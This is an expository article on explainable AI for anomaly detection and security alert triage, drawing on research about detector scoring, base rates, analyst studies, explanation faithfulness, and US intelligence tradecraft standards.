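# Explainable AI for decision support: what explanation methods have and have not delivered

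## How an anomaly detector works and what an explanation could add

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the effort to build software whose outputs come with reasons that people can understand, check and defend. It matters most when people use the software's output to make decisions, as in anomaly detection. An anomaly detector is a program that scores how far an event departs from a learned or assumed pattern of normal activity. Banks use detectors to find suspicious payments, hospitals to find signs of disease, and network operators to find possible intrusions. When a score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alert, and an analyst has to judge what the alert means and act on it or pass it on.

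Research on these detectors has mostly focused on accuracy. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) describes two decades of work that improved the detectors' scores but left practitioners to explain them.

Suppose a company server sends an unusually large volume of data at 3 a.m., and a detector raises an alert. The cause is a full backup that runs once a quarter, so the detector's training data held little or nothing like it. This alert is called a benign trigger, which means that the detector correctly flagged unusual activity, but the activity was legitimate. A thief copying the company's files can produce much the same pattern, so the analyst starts from the same alert in both cases.

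Alerts of this kind are inherent to anomaly detection. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts two strategies for catching intruders. Signature detection looks for behavior already described as bad, and tends to miss new attacks. Anomaly detection treats everything unusual as suspect, so it may catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless events such as the quarterly backup.

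### Scoring by reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle. The detector first turns an event into a list of n numbers, such as the volume sent and the time of day. The front half of the network, the encoder, compresses those numbers into a shorter list. The back half, the decoder, expands the short list into n numbers again. Training adjusts the network until its output matches its input as closely as possible on normal events. Since the short list has no room for a full copy, the network has to exploit regularities in the normal data, such as the fact that servers are quiet at night. An event that breaks those regularities should come out distorted, and the amount of distortion is the anomaly score. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give the usual formula, the mean squared error:

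L(x, x̂) = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Here x is the event and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of it.

Suppose the detector uses four inputs, rescaled to comparable units: volume sent, hours outside the working day, number of destinations, and failed logins. The backup's inputs are (9, 3, 1, 0), and the network reconstructs them as (2, 2, 1, 0). The squared differences are 49, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 12.5. If ordinary nights score below 1, the backup stands out sharply. Volume accounts for 49 of the 50 units of squared error, and the true volume was higher than the reconstruction. The formula does not explain why the network produced a 2 for volume, which depends on its many internal weights.

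The method assumes that the network will reconstruct unusual events badly, but sometimes it reconstructs them well. Bouman and Heskes start with a toy case in which two inputs are always equal, so the data lie on a diagonal line. A network can learn to reproduce this line perfectly, and it will then also reproduce points on the line far beyond the training data. On the server, if volume and connection time always rose in step during training, an enormous transfer with a proportionate connection time might score close to zero. They found the same problem in a network trained on images of handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They constructed an image that resembled none of these digits, and its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47.

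Whether these failures occurred depended on the random starting point and the choice of digits. Someone who has only normal data to test on cannot be sure whether a given network will fail on future events, though Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for such failures. Explanations attached to alerts do not help find them, because an event with a low score never raises an alert.

### Scoring by isolation

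An isolation forest builds no picture of normal events to compare against. It measures how easily random cuts separate one event from the rest. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out the procedure. Draw a random sample of ψ events. Choose one input at random, choose a cut point at random between its lowest and highest values in the sample, and divide the events into those below and those above. Do the same again within each part, until every event stands alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The number of cuts it takes to reach an event's final position is its path length, h. The forest consists of many such trees, and the score depends on the average path length, E[h], across them:

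s = 2^(−E[h] / c(ψ)), where c(ψ) = 2H(ψ−1) − 2(ψ−1)/ψ

H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The term c(ψ) comes from the theory of search trees and gives a typical path length for a sample of size ψ. An event with exactly that path length scores 0.5, and shorter paths give scores closer to 1.

With a single input, the trees don't need to be simulated. Szalai and Horváth re-derive an exact formula for the average over infinitely many trees, each using the full sample and no depth limit. Each gap between neighboring values adds to the average its length divided by the distance from the event to the gap's far end.

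Suppose the server sent 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50 gigabytes at 3 a.m. on six different nights. For the 50-gigabyte night, the gap from 5 to 50 contributes 45/45, or 1, to the average number of cuts, and the four small gaps contribute 1/46, 1/47, 1/48 and 1/49, for a total of about 1.08. For the 3-gigabyte night, the contributions are 1/2, 1, 1, 1/2 and 45/47, for a total of about 3.96. With six events c is 2.9, so the 50-gigabyte backup scores 0.77 and the ordinary 3-gigabyte night scores 0.39. The first cut is equally likely to land anywhere between 1 and 50, so 45 times out of 49 it lands between 5 and 50 and isolates the backup immediately.

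By the same arithmetic, the backup's score would have risen only to 0.79 if it had moved 500 gigabytes. If a server that sends 46 to 50 gigabytes on five nights sends 1 gigabyte on the sixth, perhaps because a backup failed, that night also scores 0.77. *Autoencoders for strategic decision support* (2020) points out that an isolation forest, unlike an autoencoder, gives no insight into the size or sign of a deviation. Both designs would flag the backup, but an accurate explanation would differ, because the autoencoder failed to reproduce the event from regularities in past data, while the forest needed very few cuts to separate it.

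### Thresholds and the scarcity of real attacks

A score raises an alert only when it crosses a threshold that people choose. A common method is to score the normal training data and set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the 95th. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which deals with networks of connected vehicles, uses the 99th in most of its trials. A threshold at the 99th percentile leaves about 1% of the harmless training events above it, so if live traffic resembles the training data, roughly 1% of harmless live events will raise alerts too.

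Even a 1% false positive rate can produce too many false alerts when most events are harmless. For example, if 100 of a network's 1,000,000 events are attacks, a detector that flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the other events produces 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
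| All events | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are real. That is just under 1%, from a detector that most people would call 99% accurate.

Axelsson works through the same calculation for a medical test, with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and then applies it to computer security. The base rate is the share of events that are attacks, and the base-rate fallacy is ignoring it. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would add only one real alert. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more. Cutting it tenfold, to 0.1%, would make about 9% of alerts real, and it would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of them to be real. Axelsson's own scenario was harsher, with two intrusions a day among a million log records. Even a detector that missed nothing would then need a false-alarm rate of about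 one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. The arithmetic still applies, although the detectors Axelsson reviewed are long obsolete.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more attacks. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing the threshold, because a detector that never raised an alert would still classify 99.99% of the events in the table correctly. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), which tests detectors on the kind of network that controls electrical substations, warns that accuracy can mislead in this way and recommends that operators reset thresholds on a sample of their own normal traffic before deployment.

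An analyst who spent five minutes on each of the 10,098 alerts would need about 840 hours. Closing every alert unread would be the right decision 99% of the time, but the analyst would miss every attack the detector had caught. Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a system once about half of its alarms were false, well below the 99% here. That estimate came from research on power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

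The same numbers give a standard for judging explanations. The odds that an alert is a real attack are 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101. To bring one alert up to even odds, an analyst needs evidence that is about 101 times as common in real attacks as in false alarms. "An unusually large transfer at an unusual hour" is far weaker evidence, since it describes the backup as well as it describes a theft. An entry in the backup schedule that matched the server, time and volume would be strong evidence that the alert was harmless. But the schedule is not among the detector's inputs, so even a complete explanation of how the detector works would not mention it.

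### Four questions behind one alert

Explaining an alert can mean saying why the model scored the event highly, what caused the event, whether the event is harmful, or what the analyst should do.

The backup scored high because its volume far exceeded the autoencoder's reconstruction. Even a perfect explanation of the score leaves three questions open: what caused the event, whether it is harmful, and what to do about it. The cause is a scheduled job, which the analyst learns from the schedule or from whoever runs the server. Knowing the cause does not quite settle whether the event is harmful, because someone could have redirected the backup to a storage account outside the company. If the event is harmless, the analyst still has to choose between closing this one alert and writing a rule that suppresses all alerts from this server at 3 a.m. That rule would also hide a theft timed to coincide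 with the next backup.

Ding, Seleznev and colleagues (2023), in *From Explanation to Action*, build a similar separation into software for fraud analysts. Their system detects anomalies and reports which inputs mattered. The analyst then verifies whether a group of anomalies is real fraud before designing a new detection rule. They require this check because statistical outliers are not always interesting. Their example is the jump in sales at Christmas, which, like the backup, is far from the average but not a problem.

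Li and colleagues start from the definition of an anomaly. A bank, for example, wants to find fraud, but its detector may capture only unusually high payments or payments from places the customer has never been. The explanation method may then report that a payment stood out because it happened at midnight. These are three different definitions of an anomalous payment. The detector may not detect what the bank cares about, and the explanation may not describe what the detector responded to. Better explanation methods can fix the second mismatch but not the first, because unusual payments are not the same thing as fraudulent ones. A good explanation may still help someone notice the difference.

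Explaining the score can still save a lot of work. *PROVEX* (2025) adds explanations to a detector that tracks how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. The detector's alerts otherwise give only a time range and a set of entities. In a test attack, the explanation highlighted a web server starting a command shell that then read sensitive files, so an analyst would know where to look first. The evidence that these explanations are useful is thin, consisting of feedback from peers and the developers' own reading of the case. The case was also a known attack, so the unusual activity was the harmful activity. In the backup example, an equally good explanation would lead the analyst to a large but innocent transfer.

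### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is produced in a separate step after the model's output. One common form gives each input a share of the credit for the score. An inherent explanation needs no extra step, because the model is simple enough for its own workings to serve as the explanation. For example, if a detector's only rule is to raise an alert when a server sends more than 20 gigabytes between midnight and 5 a.m., that rule explains every alert. Li and colleagues count rule-based models and shallow decision trees as inherently interpretable, but not isolation forests. A single tree in an isolation forest is easy to follow, but the score is an average over many random trees, so reading one of them explains little about the score.

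Some post-hoc methods do not use the detector. Li and colleagues distinguish explaining a model from explaining only the data. Explaining only the data is the best anyone can do when the detector is secret or an expert found the anomaly by hand. Someone who compares the backup with the server's earlier traffic can show that 50 gigabytes is a lot for that machine, but can only guess whether the detector raised its alert for that reason.

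Explanations also differ in scope. *Agentic AI for autonomous anomaly management in complex systems* (2025) defines a global explanation as a description of a detector's overall logic and a local explanation as one that covers a single flagged event. An example of a global explanation is "Volume and hour drive most of this detector's scores, and it takes no account of where the data goes." A local explanation might be "This transfer scored highly because 50 gigabytes left a server that usually sends 5 or less." Analysts handle alerts one at a time, so they pay most attention to local explanations, but they need a global explanation to learn what the detector leaves out. If the destination is not among the inputs, no local explanation will mention that the data went to the company's own backup storage, so analysts can't infer anything from the omission.

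### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced a model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers have often confused the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

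Suppose the backup alert arrives with the sentence "This server sent data at 3 a.m., when nobody is at work." Most analysts would find that plausible, but it is harder to tell whether it is faithful. In the autoencoder example, the hour contributed only 1 of the 50 units of squared error, which suggests that it hardly mattered. However, the network may have reconstructed the volume as 2 because it was night, and might have reconstructed it as 8 for the same transfer at noon. Running the detector again with only the hour changed would be a good test. If the score stays the same, the sentence is unfaithful. Conversely, "Input 1 exceeded its reconstruction by 7 units" is faithful because it states exactly what the formula computed, but a new analyst might not find it plausible.

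Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

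*LExT* (2025) also found this gap when it scored language models on the plausibility and faithfulness of their explanations, using medical questions. Two medical models, MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral, gave highly plausible explanations but scored poorly on faithfulness, BioMistral especially. The general-purpose models Llama and Gemma did well on both.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same test to models called inherently interpretable, because they treat that label as a claim that needs checking. They cite attention, a mechanism in language models that gives some words more weight than others. Researchers thought these weights directly showed a model's reasons until later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

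Jacovi and Goldberg also think that a yes-or-no standard for faithfulness is too strict. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. An explanation method for the server's detector might be reliable for simple jumps in volume but misleading for odd combinations of hour and destination. An analyst who knew this could tell which explanations to double-check.

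## Why an alert alone does not settle what to do

Many organizations send their alerts to a security operations center, a team that watches their computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts have to either close each alert or escalate it to someone more senior. To decide, they usually need facts that the alert does not contain.

### From first triage to escalation

*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji et al., 2019) describes a common division of the work. Tier 1 analysts investigate alerts as they arrive and escalate those that exceed their skills or responsibilities. Tier 2 analysts work out which systems an attack has affected and can block traffic or disable accounts. Large organizations may add more tiers, whose work includes searching for intruders no detector has caught.

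For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent about 14 months in a university's center, where two of them worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. A typical alert there required a chain of searches, each of which needed the result of the one before. Suppose a computer on the network has contacted a suspicious outside address. The analyst first checks that address against services that list malicious ones, then searches the logs for the internal address that communicated with it. Because networks reassign internal addresses, the analyst also has to find out which device was using that one at the time, and finally who the device belongs to. The systems were not connected, so analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one browser tab to another, and only a small fraction of the time judging whether the alert was a real intrusion.

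For the quarterly backup, these searches would turn up a storage service with a clean record, a file server, and the person who runs it, but would not show that a backup was due that night.

*SherAgent* (2026), which uses data from a working security operations center (SOC), puts the human work at 10 to 20 minutes per high-severity alert. That center had hundreds of high-priority alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours. This workload is one reason for the interest in language-model agents that do tier 1 triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five such agents.

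When an alert is escalated, the next analyst has different questions to answer. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who fails twice to log in to a company network from an outside address, succeeds on the third attempt, and then transfers data to an internal machine. A tier 1 analyst has to judge whether an employee mistyped a password or an attacker guessed it. A tier 2 analyst checks whether other machines are affected and whether the address has appeared in known attacks. A tier 3 analyst searches the receiving machine for traces of an intruder and refines the detection rules.

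In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstruct a real attack on the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, then used it to scan other machines and guess their passwords. The monitoring tool raised about 1,100 alerts, and all but one concerned what the hijacked server did after the break-in. Analysts cut the server off and confirmed that a downloaded file was malicious, but they still had to establish how the attacker had got in and what else was affected. The center's investigations after successful attacks took 53 days on average.

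### Benign triggers in practice

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently raised alerts when no security event had occurred. The researchers concluded that most of these alerts were benign triggers, not errors by the tools.

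The interviewees distinguished benign triggers from false alarms, in which nothing relevant to security has happened. One rule flagged outdated versions of the Java software platform, which have known weaknesses. The rule was always right, but many companies kept running old versions, so it produced a flood of alerts. One analyst was misled by a customer's network that went quiet on Fridays because the customer had a different working week. Others investigated a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

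The line between the two is not always clear. One shop sold a "drop table", probably a folding side table, and every sale set off an alert. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers sometimes try to send it through a website. The rule correctly matched the words, but nobody had issued a command. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because it might also catch a real attack.

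The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better-written rule can remove false alarms, but recognizing a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organization.

Yang and colleagues studied the 115 million network alerts that the supercomputing center's monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and about 0.01% were related to successful attacks. The base-rate calculation would lead one to expect a tiny share of real attacks. The tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, although an automatic system has handled some of them since 2020. Network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The center runs an unusually open research network, so the proportions may differ in a company.

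Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said that false positives were not a major issue for their center. They dealt with them by adjusting the rules, although one manager warned that eliminating every false positive would mean missing some real attacks.

Alahmadi and colleagues set out partly to explain this result. If practitioners count only a tool's errors as false positives, they can have few false positives and still get many useless alerts. That would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has shown that Kokulu's interviewees used the term this way. Both samples were also small and not random, so the results may differ simply because the centers did.

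The two studies agree more about context. In Kokulu's interviews, 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers complained that they could not see enough of the network and its devices, which was the most common complaint. Some centers had no full list of the organization's machines. Without one, an analyst may struggle to tell whether a server sending out 50 gigabytes is supposed to make backups.

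### Alert fatigue and the Target breach

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust that sets in when people receive too many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces it to detection rules that aim to miss very little and so produce more alerts than analysts can handle.

The best-known case of an ignored alert is the 2013 breach of Target, an American retailer. Attackers installed malware on Target's network to steal customers' card data. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a $1.6 million detection tool that Target had installed months earlier detected the malware. Analysts in Bangalore saw the alert and escalated it to Target's center in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

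Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the alert. They also say that most centers avoid automatic responses because they distrust their tools and a mistaken response could disrupt business. Kokulu and colleagues say only that the reasons for the inaction are unknown. The case shows that detection and escalation can both work and still achieve nothing if nobody acts on the alert. Because the reasons for the inaction are uncertain, it does not prove that fatigue caused the failure or that a better explanation would have prevented it.

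How organizations manage analysts can add to the problem. Some centers judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards haste. Interviewees at outside contractors said their analysts instead passed on anything suspicious, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent, which left customers with more alerts to sort through.

### What analysts want from an alert

Alahmadi and colleagues heard four kinds of complaint. Some alerts were unreliable, often because a rule was too broad or depended on details that attackers change, such as internet addresses. Traditional tools were hard to customize. Commercial tools were often black boxes, with secret detection logic and a one-sentence description of each alert, so analysts had to inspect the raw traffic to see what had triggered the alert. Encryption can make that inspection impossible. Finally, alerts lacked context, such as what a machine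 was for and who owned it.

From these complaints, the researchers concluded that an alert should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable (REACT). "Explainable" means that someone who is not an AI expert can understand the reasons. "Analytical" means that the system helps answer the questions analysts ask, such as whether the activity is still going on. A contextual system takes account of facts like working hours, and a transferable one can adapt to a new organization's network. The list is a reasonable summary of what the interviewees lacked, but is less certain to describe what analysts need from AI. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools, so most of the complaints were about older, rule-based ones. The interviewees also worked mainly in Britain and in the security industry.

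In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov showed machine-generated explanations to ten people at one security operations center. The study compared two alerts for a scan, in which someone probes a computer for ways in. The first came from a rule that raises an alert when one address sends more than 50 packets of a certain kind in a second, and participants could read the rule. The second came from a neural network and was shown with the three inputs that mattered most according to SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a score.

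The participants valued seeing inputs they would not otherwise have considered. One said this would speed up the work, but overall the group saw no time advantage over the rule-based alert. They found the machine-learning alert required more expertise and gave too little explanation to support a decision. Many wanted to know more about how the model worked in general, which the researchers had expected to interest only developers. When asked what makes a good alert, they mentioned facts that neither method supplies, such as which machines are internal, what earlier alerts of the same type turned out to be, and how often the rule or model has been right.

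Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 practitioners and interviewed 24, and found similar priorities. During triage, the interviewees wanted a short reason, such as a match with a known malicious domain, and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of each input's contribution. They also wanted explanations to draw on the organization's own history and to connect separate alerts to explain the whole attack.

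According to the study's abstract, participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, but the study offers little evidence for this. The researchers give no survey figures on this point, and the closest interview remark comes from one analyst, who said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time. No participant had to choose between an accurate tool and a well-explained one. The finding would be worrying if it held, because an explanation can seem relevant without being faithful.

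Rastogi and colleagues also propose that analysts' trust rises with the amount of detail up to a point and then falls. They published part of the data behind this claim, trust scores for ten analysts. The scores average 4.8 out of 10 for low detail, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high, so they show the rise but not the fall.

Breaking an anomaly down by input was more popular at a German power plant. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues interviewed five operators about a dashboard built on an autoencoder. All five gave the highest rating to a chart that divides the reconstruction error among the plant's sensors, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague to look for the fault. Each sensor sits on a particular piece of equipment, so knowing which one deviated narrows the search for a cause much more than knowing that a server sent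 an unusual volume of data.

The operators agreed that AI could alert them but should never intervene on its own. They were also wary of a button for rejecting alerts, since a colleague who rejected every alert could train the system to stop flagging real faults. These opinions come from interviews of about 15 minutes, and the researchers worked for the companies that built the dashboard and ran the plant. Nobody measured whether the operators found faults faster.

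### Right decisions without the right reasons

Analysts may want their tools to explain alerts, but they also have to explain their own decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how well they do this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* In April 2025, they gave 12 full-time analysts at one security operations center in the German-speaking region six cases each, drawn from alerts the center had received weeks earlier. For each case, the analysts decided whether the alert was true or false and wrote down why. They had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but could not use AI or talk to each other. Three reviewers then assessed their reasons.

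The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. They gave reasons for 57 of those decisions, but only 22 of the reasons, or 39%, matched the root cause.

| Case | Right answer | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct reasons (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | Harmless | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | Harmless | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | Real | 9 | 5 |
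| Windows checking its internet connection | Harmless | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions over Wi-Fi | Harmless | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

The reasons in the table add up to 23, one more than the published total. The 83% is also less impressive than it sounds. Four of the six cases were harmless, so an analyst who dismissed every alert would have scored 67%.

The scheduled scan closely resembles the quarterly backup. Analysts explained the scan better than any other case, because the center's database of devices identified the machine as a scanner. In the developer case, no single record explained the traffic as clearly. Eleven analysts recognized that the traffic was harmless, but only one gave the accepted reason, that the center explicitly allowed developers to run such tests.

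Many participants blamed missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the device database. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against that database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who gave good reasons, and one of the weakest sets of reasons came from someone with more than ten years in information technology.

The study covers one center and six hand-picked cases, so it does not establish 39% as a general rate. The participants had about five minutes per case, and none had been a security analyst for more than three years. In normal work, 92% of them would consult colleagues when unsure. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the cause but expressed it badly. The scoring also involved judgment. In the developer case, one reviewer had rejected the only accepted answer, "developer test",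 as too vague. The right answer to the Windows case is also uncertain, because the researchers list the case as harmless but describe it in a footnote as a true alarm.

A wrong reason can do harm even when the decision is right. Analysts hand cases over to each other, write incident reports and answer to auditors and customers. If the only recorded reason is that everything was normal, nobody can tell later whether the analyst checked or guessed.

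An analyst who makes the right decision for the wrong reason can also mislead colleagues. One participant correctly dismissed the developer traffic but explained it as a download of Ubuntu, an operating system. This center wants analysts to investigate such downloads because they can conceal malicious activity. A colleague who learned from that explanation might close a later alert about an Ubuntu download that should be escalated.

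Software that drafted the reasons would fill the gaps in the record, but it might not help analysts understand their cases. Some of the answers the reviewers rejected were already copied from the system's output.

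## What intelligence standards and laws require of a machine's reasons

American intelligence agencies have written rules on how analysts must justify their conclusions, and these rules grew out of a mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. In October 2002, the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, which concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program.

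Much of the biological case came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. German intelligence passed the claims on, and American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports of them, which made one person's story look like a lot of evidence. CIA officers could not question Curveball until 2004, and in 2011 he admitted to making the story up.

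*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the present rules to a law that Congress passed in 2004, after the estimate. The law required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of their finished reports. ODNI issued the rules in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015, with minor later amendments), covers analytic reports from all the agencies.

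### What analysts must show

The directive contains nine tradecraft standards, and five are directly relevant to reports that a machine helps to write. Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind their judgments and describe whatever affects a source's quality, such as its age, motives or the chance of deception. Under this rule, analysts who relied on Curveball would have to disclose that American officers had never questioned him.

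Analysts must also express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, "very unlikely" 5 to 20%, and "almost no chance" 1 to 5%. They must state their confidence in a judgment in a separate sentence from the probability. An analyst can, for example, be highly confident that the odds of an event are even. A machine's score can easily be mistaken for a probability. The isolation forest gave the quarterly backup a score of 0.77, which looks like "likely" on the directive's scale, but the score only reflects how few cuts isolate the event. In the base-rate example, fewer than 1% of alerts were real attacks, which is below the bottom of the scale.

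Reports must separate information from assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. The directive does not cover server alerts, but the backup example illustrates the difference. The information is that 50 gigabytes left the server at 3 a.m., the assumption is that the backup schedule is accurate, and the judgment is that the transfer was the backup. Analysts should also explain what happens to a judgment if an assumption proves wrong. If the schedule were inaccurate, the judgment that the transfer was the backup would lose most of its support.

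Analysts have to assess plausible alternatives too, such as a thief who timed the transfer to coincide with the backup. They should name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely, such as a destination outside the company. Finally, the argument has to be clear and consistent and acknowledge contrary evidence. IARPA, the agencies' research arm, is trying to support this task with software through its REASON program.

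### McMahon's surveillance example

McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard. It describes what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet two of these requirements: separating information from interpretation and analyzing alternatives.

In McMahon's example, a surveillance team following a suspect in an espionage case reports that the suspect ran several stop lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and then pulled over. If an AI tool summarizes this by writing that the suspect drove "evasively", it replaces three observations with a judgment about the suspect's intentions. An analyst who reads only the summary can't tell whether the team made that judgment or the tool added it.

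McMahon would have the tool report the observations, quote the record exactly, and cite the document so the analyst can open it. The tool may then add that such driving can indicate counter-surveillance (trying to detect or shake off followers), but only if it cites a source that describes what counter-surveillance looks like. The analyst can decide whether that source is reliable and fits the case. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusion.

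To meet the requirement on alternatives, the tool must also give another plausible explanation, list its assumptions, and explain why it is less convincing. For instance, the suspect might have been lost or drunk. Three driving errors do little to rule that out, so the tool would need more evidence, such as a record of how the suspect drives on other days, to justify ranking the sinister explanation first.

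McMahon's paper provides a checklist but reports no trial of an actual tool, so it gives no evidence of how often tools would pass. Some items are much easier to check than others. An analyst can compare a quotation with the original word for word, but the requirement that a judgment be plausible and fit the evidence is a weaker test, because a wrong judgment can meet it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight.

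### Changes since 2024

Directive 203 does not mention AI. McMahon proposed adding a paragraph that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The published directive still has no such paragraph. ODNI put its AI rules in a separate document, Directive 505, which it signed in January 2025.

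That directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow Directive 203 where it is relevant. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw using AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must also keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable. These provisions would help an analyst find the surveillance report behind the word "evasively", but would not require anyone to establish why the tool used that word.

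In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum that Directive 505 built on. The new memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to update their policies to match. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not require their outputs to be explained.

CIA analysts are experimenting with how to validate and cite what AI tells them, according to the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, cited in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the tradecraft standards should cover the data that go into an AI tool, the prompts analysts give it and the reasons for choosing a particular model. Analysts could not always supply such a record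 because, as McMahon points out, they may not know that AI has already processed the material they are searching.

### Evidence and inner process

Almost everything in Directive 203 concerns evidence and argument that a reader can check, rather than how the analyst reached the conclusion. An analyst might start from a hunch and look for supporting reports afterward, and the finished product could still cite good sources, state its assumptions and weigh the alternatives.

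The directive requires analysts to be aware of their own reasoning and to identify the sources they base their judgments on. A strict reading would rule out an AI tool that produced an answer first and then searched for documents to cite. But if the documents were genuine and supported the answer, a reviewer could not detect that order from the finished report alone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published principles that do cover the inner process, in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). They are meant for systems that are intended or required to be explainable. The principles are guidance, and NIST cannot enforce them.

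The "explanation" principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons for its output or process, so even a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The "meaningful" principle requires that the intended audience understand the explanation, which depends on who they are and what they need it for. For example, a tornado warning gives the public enough reason to take shelter while explaining very little about the weather.

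"Explanation accuracy" requires an explanation to correctly reflect why the system produced its output, so it corresponds closely to faithfulness. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision. A detector could correctly flag a theft because of the volume of data, while its explanation attributed the alert to the time of day. It could also flag a harmless backup and accurately explain how it arrived at the score.

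The last principle, "knowledge limits", requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has enough confidence in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry to identify the species, it should report that instead of guessing.

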